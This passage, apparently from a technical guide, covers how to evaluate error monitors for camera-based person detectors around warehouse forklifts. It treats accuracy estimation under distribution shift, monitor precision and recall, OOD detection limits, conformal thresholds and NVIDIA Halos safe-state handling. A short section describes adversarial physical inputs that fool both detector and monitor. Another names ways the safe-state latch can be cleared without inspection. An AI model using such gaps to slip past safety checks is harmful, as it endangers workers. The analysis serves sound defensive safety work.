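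Garg and colleagues considered an estimator that knows everything about the old images and their correct answers, and everything about the new images except the answers. They proved that it can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new images only if this knowledge and the assumptions about what has changed leave just one possibility for how the correct answers depend on the images. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier, and no single method works for every kind of change.

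Related results cover other tasks. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which old labelled data and new unlabelled data can't settle which features a classifier should use, because only the labelling has changed. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels when they are unsure. The paper proves that two situations can look identical in unlabelled data but require different sets. A classifier can be reliable in both only if it returns unnecessarily large sets in one.

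Every label-free estimate therefore rests on an assumption about what has changed. Suppose the occupied-or-empty classifier was tested on 1,000 labelled frames, half of them occupied. It called 450 of the 500 empty frames empty, and also 150 of the 500 occupied ones, which is an error rate of 20 percent. This month it calls 780 of 1,000 frames empty, up from 600. If the monitor sees only these answers, the estimate depends on the assumption:

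| Assumption | Calculation | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer is wrong as often as before | 25% of 780 + 12.5% of 220 | 22% |
| The aisle is quieter, and the classifier handles occupied and empty frames as well as before | 10% of 800 empty frames + 30% of 200 occupied frames | 14% |
| Half of the frames are still occupied | 500 occupied frames, but only 220 reported | At least 28% |

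The same 780 answers could mean that the classifier has improved or become much worse. The 22 percent figure is based on the assumption of *covariate shift*, in which the correct answer for a given image stays the same. The 14 percent figure is based on *label shift*, in which the classes look the same but their proportions change. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that a method that is right under one of these assumptions is wrong under the other. The 28 percent figure is based on the assumption from the radar study. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lists other requirements of published methods, such as having the user specify which features have changed.

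Sometimes an operator can check an assumption without labelling any frames. Records from the warehouse's entrance gate might show whether the aisle is quieter this month, and the safety officer will know about a new stacking limit. An operator who reports an estimated accuracy should also state the assumption it depends on.

### What a labelled sample adds

Labels can distinguish the two warehouses, provided the labellers apply the current rule. In a random sample of 300 loads, they should find about 15 errors where the limit is still 2 metres and about 60 where it has changed.

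A sample without any errors also has a precise meaning. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent frames contain no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1 percent and n = 300, this probability is 0.049. So if the true error rate were 1 percent or more, a sample of 300 frames would contain no errors less than 5 percent of the time. An operator who finds none can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. Lowering this limit to 0.1 percent requires 3,000 frames without an error, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.050. As a rule of thumb, the limit for a sample without errors is 3 divided by the number of frames. The limit rises to about 1.6 percent with one error in 300 frames and 2.6 percent with three.

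These limits apply to the average over all frames, which can be good even when performance is poor on the frames that matter most. If only 30 of the 300 frames show a person, finding no missed people among them limits the miss rate to about 10 percent. Han and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to each class separately, and their method doesn't set a useful limit for a class until that class has enough labelled examples. If one frame in ten shows a person, an operator needs about 3,000 random frames to get 300 that do. Taking 300 frames in which the detector reported a person would require less labelling, but it would leave out every frame in which the detector missed the only person present.

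The calculation also requires the frames to be independent, but consecutive video frames are not. If the detector finds a worker in one frame, it will probably find the same worker in the next. In the extreme case, where each 12-second clip of 300 frames is either entirely right or entirely wrong, 300 correct frames from one clip count as one observation. With n = 1, the formula gives an upper bound of 95 percent on the error rate.

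It is better to choose 300 random moments spread over several weeks and all shifts. Even these may not be fully independent if the same six people work in the aisle every day and the detector has trouble with one person's clothing. Becker and colleagues had a similar problem with their driving photographs, which came in groups of up to 48 related images, so they treated each group as a single unit when computing margins of error.

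Labelling only the frames that a monitor has flagged does not give the detector's overall error rate, even though most of the errors should be in those frames. Suppose the detector gets 200 of 10,000 frames wrong, a true error rate of 2 percent, and the monitor flags 500 frames, including 120 of the wrong ones. The error rate among the flagged frames is 24 percent, which is far too high. Assuming that all the unflagged frames are right gives 120 errors in 10,000 frames, or 1.2 percent, which is too low because it leaves out the 80 errors among the unflagged frames.

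The operator can still label flagged frames more heavily, as long as a random sample of the unflagged frames is labelled too. Each group's error rate then counts in proportion to its share of all frames. With the true rates from this example, the result is

5% × 24% + 95% × 0.84% = 2%

In practice, the operator has to estimate the 0.84 percent from a random sample of unflagged frames. A sample of 300 would contain only two or three errors on average, so the overall estimate would still be rough.

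## Measuring what the monitor misses

An operator can score the monitor on the same labelled frames used to measure how often the base model is wrong. For each frame, the operator compares the model's detections with the ground truth and checks whether the monitor raised an alarm. Dario and colleagues count a frame as wrong if it contains at least one missed object or false detection. An operator who worries mainly about collisions might count only missed people.

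### Four outcomes in a day of frames

Each frame falls into one of four groups. The counts below are for an invented camera that sends the detector five frames a second, or 432,000 a day. The detector gets 0.1 percent of them wrong. The monitor catches 80 percent of these errors and raises an alarm on 1 percent of the frames the detector gets right.

| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor stays silent |
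|---|---|---|
| Base model wrong (432 frames) | 346 true alarms | 86 monitor misses |
| Base model right (431,568 frames) | 4,316 false alarms | 427,252 frames |

The monitor raises 4,662 alarms a day, about one every 19 seconds, and only 7 percent of them are real. If e is the detector's error rate, r the monitor's recall and a its false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

r × e / (r × e + a × (1 − e))

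Better recall would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the monitor caught every error, only 9 percent of its alarms would be real, because recall does not affect the number of false alarms on the 431,568 correct frames. For half of the alarms to be real at the current recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to 0.08 percent.

The same monitor would have far higher precision on a test set with many errors. The runway detector failed on about 20 percent of its ordinary test images, and at that error rate 95 percent of this monitor's alarms would be real. To interpret the precision on a monitor's data sheet, a buyer therefore needs to know how often the base model failed in the test.

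When errors are this rare, the labels also have to be very accurate. If labellers mislabel one frame in 1,000, about half of the apparent detector errors could be labelling errors. Public test sets have this problem too. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) examines the role of label errors and uncertain annotations in these test sets.

### Counting events instead of frames

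Warehouse staff experience a ten-second alarm as one alarm, although it covers 50 frames. Grouping frames into events can make the same monitor look better or worse.

Suppose the 432 wrong frames come from 36 occasions on which the detector loses a worker for 12 frames, or 2.4 seconds. If the frames the monitor misses are scattered at random, it raises at least one alarm on nearly every occasion. If it instead flags either all the frames of an occasion or none of them, it catches about 29 occasions and misses 7. Its recall over frames is about 80 percent in both cases.

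The false alarms may also come in runs, for example when the sun is low. If each run lasts 50 frames, the 4,316 false alarms form about 86 events, and with 29 real events, about a quarter of all events are real. If every false alarm is an isolated frame, less than 1 percent of events are real.

The rule for merging alarms can also distort the count. Isolated false alarms would come about 20 seconds apart on average. If the operator merged all alarms less than a minute apart, only about 215 false events would remain each day, but together they would cover four fifths of the day. Most real errors would then happen during one of these events by chance, and the operator would count them as detected.

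An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. One that starts in the last of the 12 frames comes 2.2 seconds after the detector lost the worker, which may be too late to stop a forklift. It is best to set the merging rule and a deadline for alarms before the test, because adjusting them afterwards is tempting.

Counting events also shows how little evidence a test contains. If the 432 wrong frames were independent, a measured recall of 80 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 76 to 84 percent. If the monitor catches 29 of 36 independent events, the interval is about 65 to 90 percent.

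### Safety gained, hazard remaining and availability lost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that take account of what the machine does after an alarm. They give each outcome a score for safety and another for useful work, then average the differences over the test data:

- *Safety gain* is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
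- *Residual hazard* is the safety score with a perfect base model minus the score with the real model and its monitor.
- *Availability cost* is the score for useful work without the monitor minus the score with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model. In the simplest version, each wrong frame the monitor accepts counts as one unit of hazard, and each correct frame it rejects as one unit of lost work. In the aisle example, the safety gain is then 0.08 percent of all frames, the residual hazard 0.02 percent, and the availability cost 1 percent. The monitor's recall is the safety gain divided by the error rate, and its false-alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the share of correct frames.

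This conversion makes the combined result of the three runway monitors look worse. Their availability cost of 0.311 means that they rejected 39 percent of the images the detector had processed correctly and caught about half of the faulty ones.

The simplest version treats all errors as equally dangerous. Guerin and colleagues point out that reading a stop sign as a 30 speed limit is worse than reading a 30 limit as a 20. In the aisle, missing a worker 3 metres in front of a forklift is much worse than reporting a coat as a person, and an operator can weight the two errors differently.

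In two experiments, the researchers scored the same monitor in two ways.

| Experiment and scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, by detector errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car, by accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone, by candidate landing zones | 0.805 | 0.195 | Not measured |
| Drone, by the zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | Not measured |

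The first experiment simulated a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars in front of a car with a ready-made detector. The researchers ran it 53 times, with 12 kinds of image fault at various strengths. The monitor stopped the car if the contrast fell too low or if the detector's boxes were inconsistent between successive frames.

Frame by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors with little downside. But 15 percent of the runs would have ended in an accident without it, and it prevented only half of these accidents. It also removed 80 percent of the driving time, because the first alarm stopped the car for the rest of the 220-frame run. An alarm in frame 20, for example, eliminated the remaining 200 frames of driving. The 80 percent loss is partly due to this strict rule, since a car that could start again would lose less time.

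In the second experiment, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone, and the monitor re-examined the candidate zones at full resolution. The monitor removed about 80 percent of the hazard when scored on the candidate zones, but about a third when scored on the zone the drone finally chose. Rejecting a good zone can leave the drone with no safe place to land, so a false alarm may reduce safety as well as availability.

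### Should a monitor look for unusual images?

Researchers have tested many monitors on how well they recognise out-of-distribution (OOD) images, without checking whether the base model got those images wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how well OOD detection could work, at best, as a substitute for detecting errors. They used the known status of each test image, ordinary or OOD, to simulate a perfect OOD detector, then counted how many of the base model's errors it caught in 54 combinations of image classifier and OOD dataset.

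Even when the OOD images showed classes the classifier hadn't been trained on, the perfect detector typically caught less than 93 percent of the errors. The errors it missed were on ordinary images, which it accepted. It did worse on images with altered brightness, blur or coarse pixels, where it also rejected many images that the classifier had labeled correctly.

These results are probably better than an operator would see, because unknown classes are rarer on a fixed camera than in such tests. Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 10,000 ordinary images wrong. If the test adds 10,000 images of unknown classes, the classifier must get them all wrong, and a perfect OOD detector catches 95 percent of the total errors. If the test adds only 100 such images, the same detector catches 17 percent.

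It is also unclear when an image is unusual enough to count as OOD. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94 percent on the original images to 80, 55 and 38 percent as the researchers made the images brighter. Someone has to decide which of these brightness levels count as OOD, but no such decision is needed to identify the classifier's errors. The choice of target also affects which monitor looks best. When Guérin and colleagues ranked six monitors by the errors they caught, the order differed from a ranking by how well they recognised OOD images.

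Larger models can also be right about unusual images. In *OODBench* (2026), the vision-language model GPT-4o answered correctly on 65 percent of one set of out-of-distribution images.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual methods are not even suited to recognising OOD images. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate cats from dogs. If a picture of an aeroplane shares some features typical of dogs, the network may classify it as a dog with high confidence. Feature-based methods test whether an image's features are far from the training features, and score-based methods test whether the network's scores leave the choice between known classes uncertain. An image from a completely different source can have features close to the training features or get a high score for one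 class, so either kind of method can miss it.

The researchers demonstrated this with a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. A Mahalanobis score distinguished pictures of dogs from these classes with an AUROC of only 0.54, because the dogs' features overlapped with those of cats. To find out how much a better method could achieve, they trained a simple classifier on both ordinary and OOD features, an advantage that no real monitor has. Even with features from a very large DINOv2 model, its AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult set of new classes.

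Adding an "anything else" class during training helped only with objects similar to the added examples. Adding this class to a deployed base model would also require retraining it.

Li and colleagues describe a fault in score-based methods, which often flag ordinary images that contain several objects because more than one label could be correct. An OOD test counts these flags as mistakes, but they may be useful to an operator. A classifier is more likely to choose a wrong label when it is unsure, so the flag may still point to an error. The four-way table can show whether it does.

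### Flaws in OOD tests for object detectors

*Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes OOD filters as common additions to object detectors. A widely used benchmark for these filters runs the detector on images that supposedly contain none of the classes it was trained on. All detections therefore count as wrong, and a filter scores well by rejecting them.

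Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found people in the supposedly unknown images, although "person" was one of the detector's known classes. The benchmark counted correct detections of these people as errors, so a filter lost points for accepting those detections.

The benchmark also leaves out objects that the detector does not report. In one set, the detector reported nothing in 59 percent of the images, so the published scores covered only about 40 percent of them. If an unfamiliar cleaning machine blocks the aisle and the detector draws no box around it, the filter has no detection to check, and the benchmark records no failure.

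Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images and counted how many unknown objects the filters found. The filters found an average of about 14 percent of objects similar to the known classes, such as a fox for a detector that knows dogs. They found between 3 and 9 percent of the least similar objects, depending on the type of filter. The AUROC was nearly the same for both groups. These percentages depend on the detector's confidence threshold, and a lower threshold would give the filters more candidates.

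Benchmarks for image classifiers usually treat all 50,000 ImageNet validation images as in-distribution, but *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) cites a relabelling project that found that 2,597 of them, about 5 percent, fit none of the 1,000 classes. When a monitor correctly flags one of these images, it counts as a false alarm. The OOD images usually come from other collections, so a monitor may also recognise them by their general look instead of their content.

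### OOD scores as an early warning

Despite these flaws, an OOD score can be useful, especially before an operator has collected any labelled errors. A classifier always mislabels an input whose class isn't among its labels, so in the novelty tests, every input that the perfect OOD detector flagged was one the classifier got wrong.

Monitors are also useful for detecting severe image faults. The stream-only runway monitor rejected every image under moderate defocus blur, as it did under heavy noise, and Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such faults are rare. But the monitor was much less reliable under moderate frosted-glass blur, where the detector failed on 39 percent of images and the monitor caught only about one in six of those failures.

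OOD scores may work best over many frames. Guérin and colleagues suggest calling a set of images OOD if the model's accuracy on the set falls below a chosen limit. They note that the OOD rate in consecutive data could then reveal a drop in performance. If the share of unusual frames in the aisle rises from 1 to 6 percent in a week, the staff have good reason to label a new random sample, though they don't need to stop a forklift for each of those frames.

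Ferreira and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the 2022 critique, still want monitor tests to include every type of unusual input that a safety analysis identifies. For the aisle, that might mean testing with fog, winter coats and a blocked lens, and reporting the detector errors the monitor catches in each case.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

*Conformal calibration* is a way of choosing a monitor's threshold so that one of its error rates has a known limit. To limit monitor misses to 5 percent, an operator could proceed as follows:

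1. Collect 99 labelled frames that the detector got wrong.
2. Compute the monitor's suspicion score for each.
3. Set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, and raise an alarm whenever a new frame scores at least that much.

Suppose the detector gets a new frame wrong. If this frame is exchangeable with the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses it only if it takes one of the five lowest places, which has a probability of 5 percent. In general, setting the threshold at the k-th lowest of n scores limits the miss rate to

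k / (n + 1)

The limit on missed errors holds even if the scores don't follow a bell curve or the monitor is poor. With a useless monitor, the threshold ends up so low that almost every frame raises an alarm. *TRIM*'s lidar monitor had to flag 76 percent of the good frames to catch 95 percent of the bad ones. An operator can limit false alarms in the same way, using the highest scores among correct frames, but a single threshold may not meet both limits.

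The 5 percent limit applies to the share of errors missed, averaged over calibration sets and future errors. The monitor could catch every error by day, miss many at night, and still meet the limit. Setting a separate limit for the night shift requires a separate set of errors from that shift. The probability that the detector is wrong when the monitor raises no alarm is a different quantity, because it also depends on how often the detector fails.

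The guarantee requires new errors to be exchangeable with the calibration errors, and a drifting camera breaks this condition. Suppose an internal monitor relies on faint traces of half-hidden workers, and dust on the lens gradually weakens them. If the scores of wrong frames are normally distributed and the dust lowers them all by one standard deviation, the miss rate rises from 5 to 26 percent. The threshold stays the same, and the calculation doesn't show that the limit no longer holds.

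Taking errors from one short clip makes the measurement unreliable even without drift, as it does in a labelled audit. Taking one frame from each of 99 separate occasions is safer. If the camera or the detector changes, the operator needs new labelled errors.

### Inputs designed to fool both programs

An attacker can create adversarial inputs with physical objects. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of painting black lines on a road so that a car mistakes them for lane markings. They warn that such inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors too, and that systems exposed to attack need monitors designed for this threat. A monitor's recall on accidental errors does not show how well it will detect attacks, because an attacker who knows about the monitor can look for inputs that it accepts. An operator who expects sabotage has to test for it separately, and a different type of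 sensor may be more useful than another monitor that uses the same images.

### What a silent monitor proves

In the aisle example, the detector is wrong on 86 of the 427,338 silent frames, or about one in 5,000, compared with one in 1,000 across all frames. Silence is therefore some evidence that the detector is right, provided the monitor catches 80 percent of errors under current conditions. A monitor that has lost its connection may also be silent, and then the error rate is still one in 1,000.

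In difficult cases, the monitor's silence is much weaker evidence that the detector is correct. Suppose the detector misses half-hidden workers half of the time, and the monitor catches only a fifth of those misses while still raising an alarm on 1 percent of correct frames. The detector is then wrong in 45 percent of the silent frames that show a half-hidden worker.

### Demonstrations, benchmark scores and inspections

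A company demonstration, such as Squint's with the Skittles, shows that a product can catch a certain kind of error under conditions the company chose, but not how often it misses such errors or raises false alarms. A benchmark score measures these rates, but only for one monitor, one base model and one set of images. Guerin and colleagues stress that a similar result isn't guaranteed with another model or in another setting.

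An outside inspection can examine what a benchmark leaves out, such as whether the designers have identified the main hazards, but its value depends on its scope. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* includes a use case in which a trailer-loading forklift works at full speed as long as the cameras report nobody in the area. NVIDIA calls this a "safety concept, inspected by TÜV Rheinland", a German testing and certification company. NVIDIA's *Robot Safety* adds that the inspection was successful.

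According to NVIDIA, TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept for this one use. A safety concept normally sets out the hazards, the functions that control them and the safe state. Inspectors can approve the concept by assuming that the detector finds people reliably, without measuring whether it does. NVIDIA names no standard, software version or detection rate in connection with the inspection. *Robot Safety* also advertises "solutions developed, tested, and inspected by TÜV Rheinland", which a buyer could easily take to mean the finished product.

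The forklift's speed depends on the detector. According to IoT Tech News, image faults such as steam force the forklift into its safe state, but if the detector missed a worker in a clear image, the forklift would not enter that state.

NVIDIA also runs the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, a US body. The accreditation confirms the lab's competence and impartiality but doesn't certify the products the lab examines. According to NVIDIA (2026), the lab helps partners prepare for certification by outside bodies, including TÜV Rheinland. NVIDIA quotes the head of TÜV Rheinland's certification body for functional safety and cybersecurity, who expects the lab's reports to "support our certification efforts". A certifier can therefore use the lab's reports but still has to make its own decision.

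A buyer can ask NVIDIA for the inspection report and check which configuration it covers and what detector miss rate it relies on. If that rate is at most one missed worker per 1,000 crossings, someone has to test it at the buyer's own dock. That would take about 3,000 independent crossings without a miss, by the rule of thumb for error-free samples.

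## Acting on an alarm

A person or a program can respond to an alarm in several ways, and every response costs something when the alarm is false.

### Five possible responses

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Danger that remains if the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | A little storage | All of it, since the machine carries on |
| Ask a person | Perhaps half a minute of attention | All of it until the person answers |
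| Discard the prediction | A correct detection, possibly of a worker | Depends on what the system assumes instead |
| Switch to another sensor | Slower work, if that sensor needs wider margins | Whatever the other sensor misses |
| Stop the machine | Lost work until it restarts | Little, once the machine is standing still |

The invented camera produces 86 false events and 29 real ones a day. If every event stops the forklift for a minute, the false ones stop it for almost an hour and a half a day. NVIDIA promotes its forklift system as allowing full-speed work when no workers are in the zone, so false stops take away the benefit the customer paid for.

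Slowing a robot disrupts its work less than stopping it, and NVIDIA's proximity example slows the robot first. However, the program that receives the example's commands collects them for a tenth of a second and then follows the most cautious one. A single false stop command therefore halts the robot, even if every other command in that interval was for normal operation.

Some machines can't reach a safe state quickly. *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) presents a fault-tolerant safety architecture for autonomous race cars, which can exceed 170 mph. Braking from that speed at 10 metres per second squared takes nearly 8 seconds and 290 metres, and the car still has to steer while braking. A forklift stops much sooner, but hard braking can tip a raised load.

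### Missing information has to count as danger

Suppose the lens above the trailer gate has fogged over, but the detector still registers a worker entering the trailer. SAIM has reported the camera as invalid, so the integrator marks the event as unhealthy, and the decision program discards it, as NVIDIA instructs.

The forklift application changes its count of people in the trailer only when it processes an event, so the count stays at zero. Without the monitor, the system would have counted the worker. With the count at zero, the rule keeps the forklift's safety function off as long as the forklift is in the trailer and the restricted zone at the gate counts as empty.

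Discarding a prediction is safe only if the system then assumes that somebody may be there. The software needs an "unknown" state besides "occupied" and "empty", and it has to treat "unknown" like "occupied". NVIDIA's published forklift rule has no such state. A developer could add one, because the gateway that passes messages from the integrator to the decision program forwards all camera verdicts, even to programs that didn't subscribe to them.

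Another option is to discard only the reassuring predictions. A fogged camera's report that nobody is within 2 metres of the robot is weak evidence, but its report of a person at 0.9 metres should still stop the robot. This would cause some needless stops, since a bad camera may also produce false detections. NVIDIA's sample code for the proximity example skips both kinds of report. If the receiving program gets no new command, it keeps the robot's last action, so a robot that was moving normally keeps moving normally.

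A single invalid camera doesn't trigger the safe state in NVIDIA's reference applications, so discarding that camera's events is reasonable only if a healthy camera covers the same area of floor.

### From a verdict to a command in Halos

The integrator marks an event as healthy or unhealthy, then sends it through the gateway in a numbered message with a checksum. The decision program checks the message, applies its rule if the event is healthy, and sends a command to the forklift's controller, which should acknowledge it within 3 seconds.

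Each step can add a delay. With the default settings in NVIDIA's configuration guide, the integrator tries up to three times to deliver a message and waits up to 2 seconds for each reply, which can take 6 seconds in total. A forklift moving at 2 metres per second travels 12 metres in that time. If the controller doesn't acknowledge a command, the decision program logs a warning, and NVIDIA says that the site then needs external safety measures.

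Five kinds of fault put the decision program into its safe state and keep it there:

| Fault | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Lost gateway heartbeats | The regular "still running" messages from the gateway have stopped |
| Integrator fault | The integrator has reported a software failure or an error mode |
| Freshness timeout | The decision program's information is too old |
| Sequence fault | A numbered message is missing, repeated or out of date |
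| All cameras invalid | SAIM trusts none of the safety-relevant cameras |

Four of these concern software and communication, and one concerns the video.

In the safe state, the forklift application repeatedly sends one command that turns the forklift's safety function back on and another that reports a software error. NVIDIA's sample code describes the first command as preventing operation.

### Releasing the safe state

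The system stays in the safe state after the fault has cleared, which engineers call *latching*. Latching is needed because the decision program can recheck its list of faults but, in NVIDIA's words, "cannot see the work area". If a worker walked into the trailer while the link was down, the program would have no record of it.

The controller has to send a request to release the latch. In NVIDIA's reference version, a program called the command receiver stands in for the forklift's controller. It asks an operator whether it is safe to return to normal, and the operator types "release". If any fault is still active, the decision program denies the request and repeats its safe-state commands. Otherwise it accepts the request, sends the command to keep the safety function on, and resets its internal state.

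It is important to inspect the trailer before this reset, because if the reset sets the count of people to zero, the system will treat a worker who is still inside as absent. The rule could then switch off the forklift's safety function the next time the forklift enters. NVIDIA tells operators to confirm that the forklift and all people are outside the trailer and the gate zone.

However, the latch can be cleared without anyone checking. When the command receiver restarts, it automatically sends a release request, which the decision program accepts if the fault has cleared. A script can also enter "release". Restarting the decision program erases the latch because the program keeps it only in memory. NVIDIA warns against using that restart as a recovery step.

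An operator who builds a real controller can close the first two gaps by requiring someone to press a physical button for every release. The button should be where that person can see clearly into the trailer, since people would be more likely to press a button in the control room without checking.

### The Perception Container Monitor

The Perception Container Monitor checks the health of the perception software's containers (the packages in which its programs run) and the data they produce, and reports one status for the entire pipeline. NVIDIA's launcher starts it by default in active mode.

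For the preview in version 1.3, NVIDIA states that the monitor "must not be used to trigger a safe state". Its output still affects decisions, because when it reports a fault, the reference decision programs log incoming events without acting on them.

Suppose the forklift is working alone in the trailer with its safety function off when the monitor reports a fault. A worker then walks through the gate, and the detector correctly reports the crossing. The decision program logs the event but keeps the count at zero and still treats the gate zone as empty. Nothing in the program's published rule would then turn the safety function back on, and the fault verdict doesn't trigger a safe state either, so the worker is in the trailer with a forklift whose safety function is off.

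The outcome depends on what was happening when the fault began. The table assumes that the fault verdict lasts and that nothing else triggers the safe state.

| Before the fault | Ignored event | Safety function afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Forklift alone in the trailer, function off | A worker enters | Off, with a worker inside |
| Forklift alone in the trailer, function off | The forklift drives out | Off, with the forklift back on the dock |
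| Forklift outside an empty trailer, function on | The forklift enters | On, so the cost is lost work |
| Forklift and worker in the trailer, function on | The worker leaves | On, so the cost is lost work |

The count would still be wrong after the monitor reported that the pipeline was healthy again, because the worker crossed the line during the fault and wouldn't cross it again until leaving.

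A different fault may trigger the safe state in time. If a required perception service has stopped, a separate check can report a software failure, which latches the safe state. That check would not help if the services were running and the monitor had flagged their data or raised a false alarm. The freshness timeout might also trip, but NVIDIA's integration guide doesn't specify whether ignored events reset it, or whether the status message that the integrator sends every 5 seconds does. An installer can find out by immobilising the forklift, forcing a fault verdict and having someone walk through the gate.

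Operators can leave this monitor out with a launch option. The decision program would then act on all events from a faulty pipeline, including wrong ones, but a false alarm could no longer make it miss a worker. A developer could instead make the decision program turn the safety function on whenever the pipeline is untrusted. This seems the better design in principle, but it comes very close to the use that NVIDIA forbids in version 1.3. For a trial at a dock, it is probably better to leave the monitor out of the decision path and inspect its verdicts separately until NVIDIA has validated it.

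### When the monitor itself fails

Heartbeats distinguish a crashed monitor from one that has found nothing wrong, but detection can be slow.

| Link | Misses allowed | Time until the system notices |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway to decision program, default | 10 | About 20 seconds |
| Decision program to command receiver, default | 10 | About 55 seconds |
| Ingestion program to integrator, as shipped | 50 | About 250 seconds |
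| Decision program to command receiver, as in NVIDIA's example commands | 100 | About 9 minutes |

NVIDIA intends the last setting only for demonstrations on unreliable networks, but it appears in the start commands that an installer would copy. SAIM also registers with the integrator, so the 250-second limit should apply to it too. If SAIM crashed just after reporting a camera as valid, the integrator might keep using that result for four minutes. A developer could shorten this by having the integrator treat a camera as invalid after it misses two or three of the reports that SAIM sends every 30 seconds.

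A heartbeat only proves that a program is running. If the message format changes, the ingestion program can silently drop every perception message and still send its heartbeat every 5 seconds. By contrast, a single missing number in the messages from the integrator to the decision program latches the safe state. To test the whole chain, someone can walk across the virtual line at the start of each shift while a colleague checks that the decision program has received the event.

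The monitor and the base model may also fail together. Suppose each is down 0.1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year. But if a tenth of the base model's downtime comes from a power supply that it shares with the monitor, both are down together for at least 53 minutes a year. A shared graphics processor has the same effect, because one driver crash can stop both programs.

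On NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer, SAIM runs on a separate vision accelerator, and the decision program can run on the Functional Safety Island, which has its own isolated hardware. NVIDIA's product brief also lists monitoring of temperature, clock and voltage. In the reference setup, though, the island's commands reach the command receiver through a program on the main processor. If that processor crashes, the island may detect the fault but be unable to signal the forklift. The brief mentions a separate safety link to sensors and actuators, which might solve this. The forklift's own controller still has to stop the forklift after a long gap in messages, since no software can send a stop command after the power has failed.

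Sometimes the monitor isn't running because someone switched it off. NVIDIA recommends its mode without SAIM as a workaround when the monitor's accelerator is unavailable. The system then starts and makes decisions as usual, but SAIM can't report a fogged lens or trigger the safe state when every camera has failed. An installer who uses this mode to get a system running may forget to change it back. Staff's everyday display should therefore show whether the monitor is running, and covering a lens after each restart is a simple way to check.

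### How much can a reviewer handle?

Having a reviewer judge an image can work better than applying a threshold, but there is little time for it. If a worker is 10 metres ahead of a forklift moving at 2 metres per second, the forklift reaches them in 5 seconds. In that time, the reviewer would have to notice the alarm, find the right camera, understand the scene and press a button. Reviewers are better suited to slower tasks, such as deciding whether to clean a lens or release the system from its safe state.

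The workload depends mostly on false alarms. STREAM-OOD would raise roughly 300 false alarms a day on eight cameras. Reviewing them at half a minute each would take two and a half hours, spread over day and night. The invented camera's 4,662 single-frame alarms a day would take 13 hours to review at 10 seconds each. Merged into 115 events, they would take about an hour at half a minute per event, or nearly eight hours for eight such cameras.

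Frequent false alarms also change how people respond. Hospital staff who hear many of them react more slowly or turn the sound down, a problem known as *alarm fatigue*. If only 7 percent of a camera's alarms are real, a guard who dismisses every one is right 93 percent of the time and may not notice for weeks that this is a bad policy. If the monitor catches 80 percent of the detector's errors, as its data sheet states, but a tired guard acts on only half of the real alarms, the monitor and guard together catch only 40 percent.

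The half in this example is an assumption, and the true share will depend on the staff, the shift and the number of alarms. An operator can measure it by occasionally adding recorded clips of real detector errors to the review queue, then checking how many the guards act on and how long they take. The test should include the end of the night shift. It also needs a way to tell guards immediately afterwards that a clip was a test, so that nobody stops a forklift because of it.
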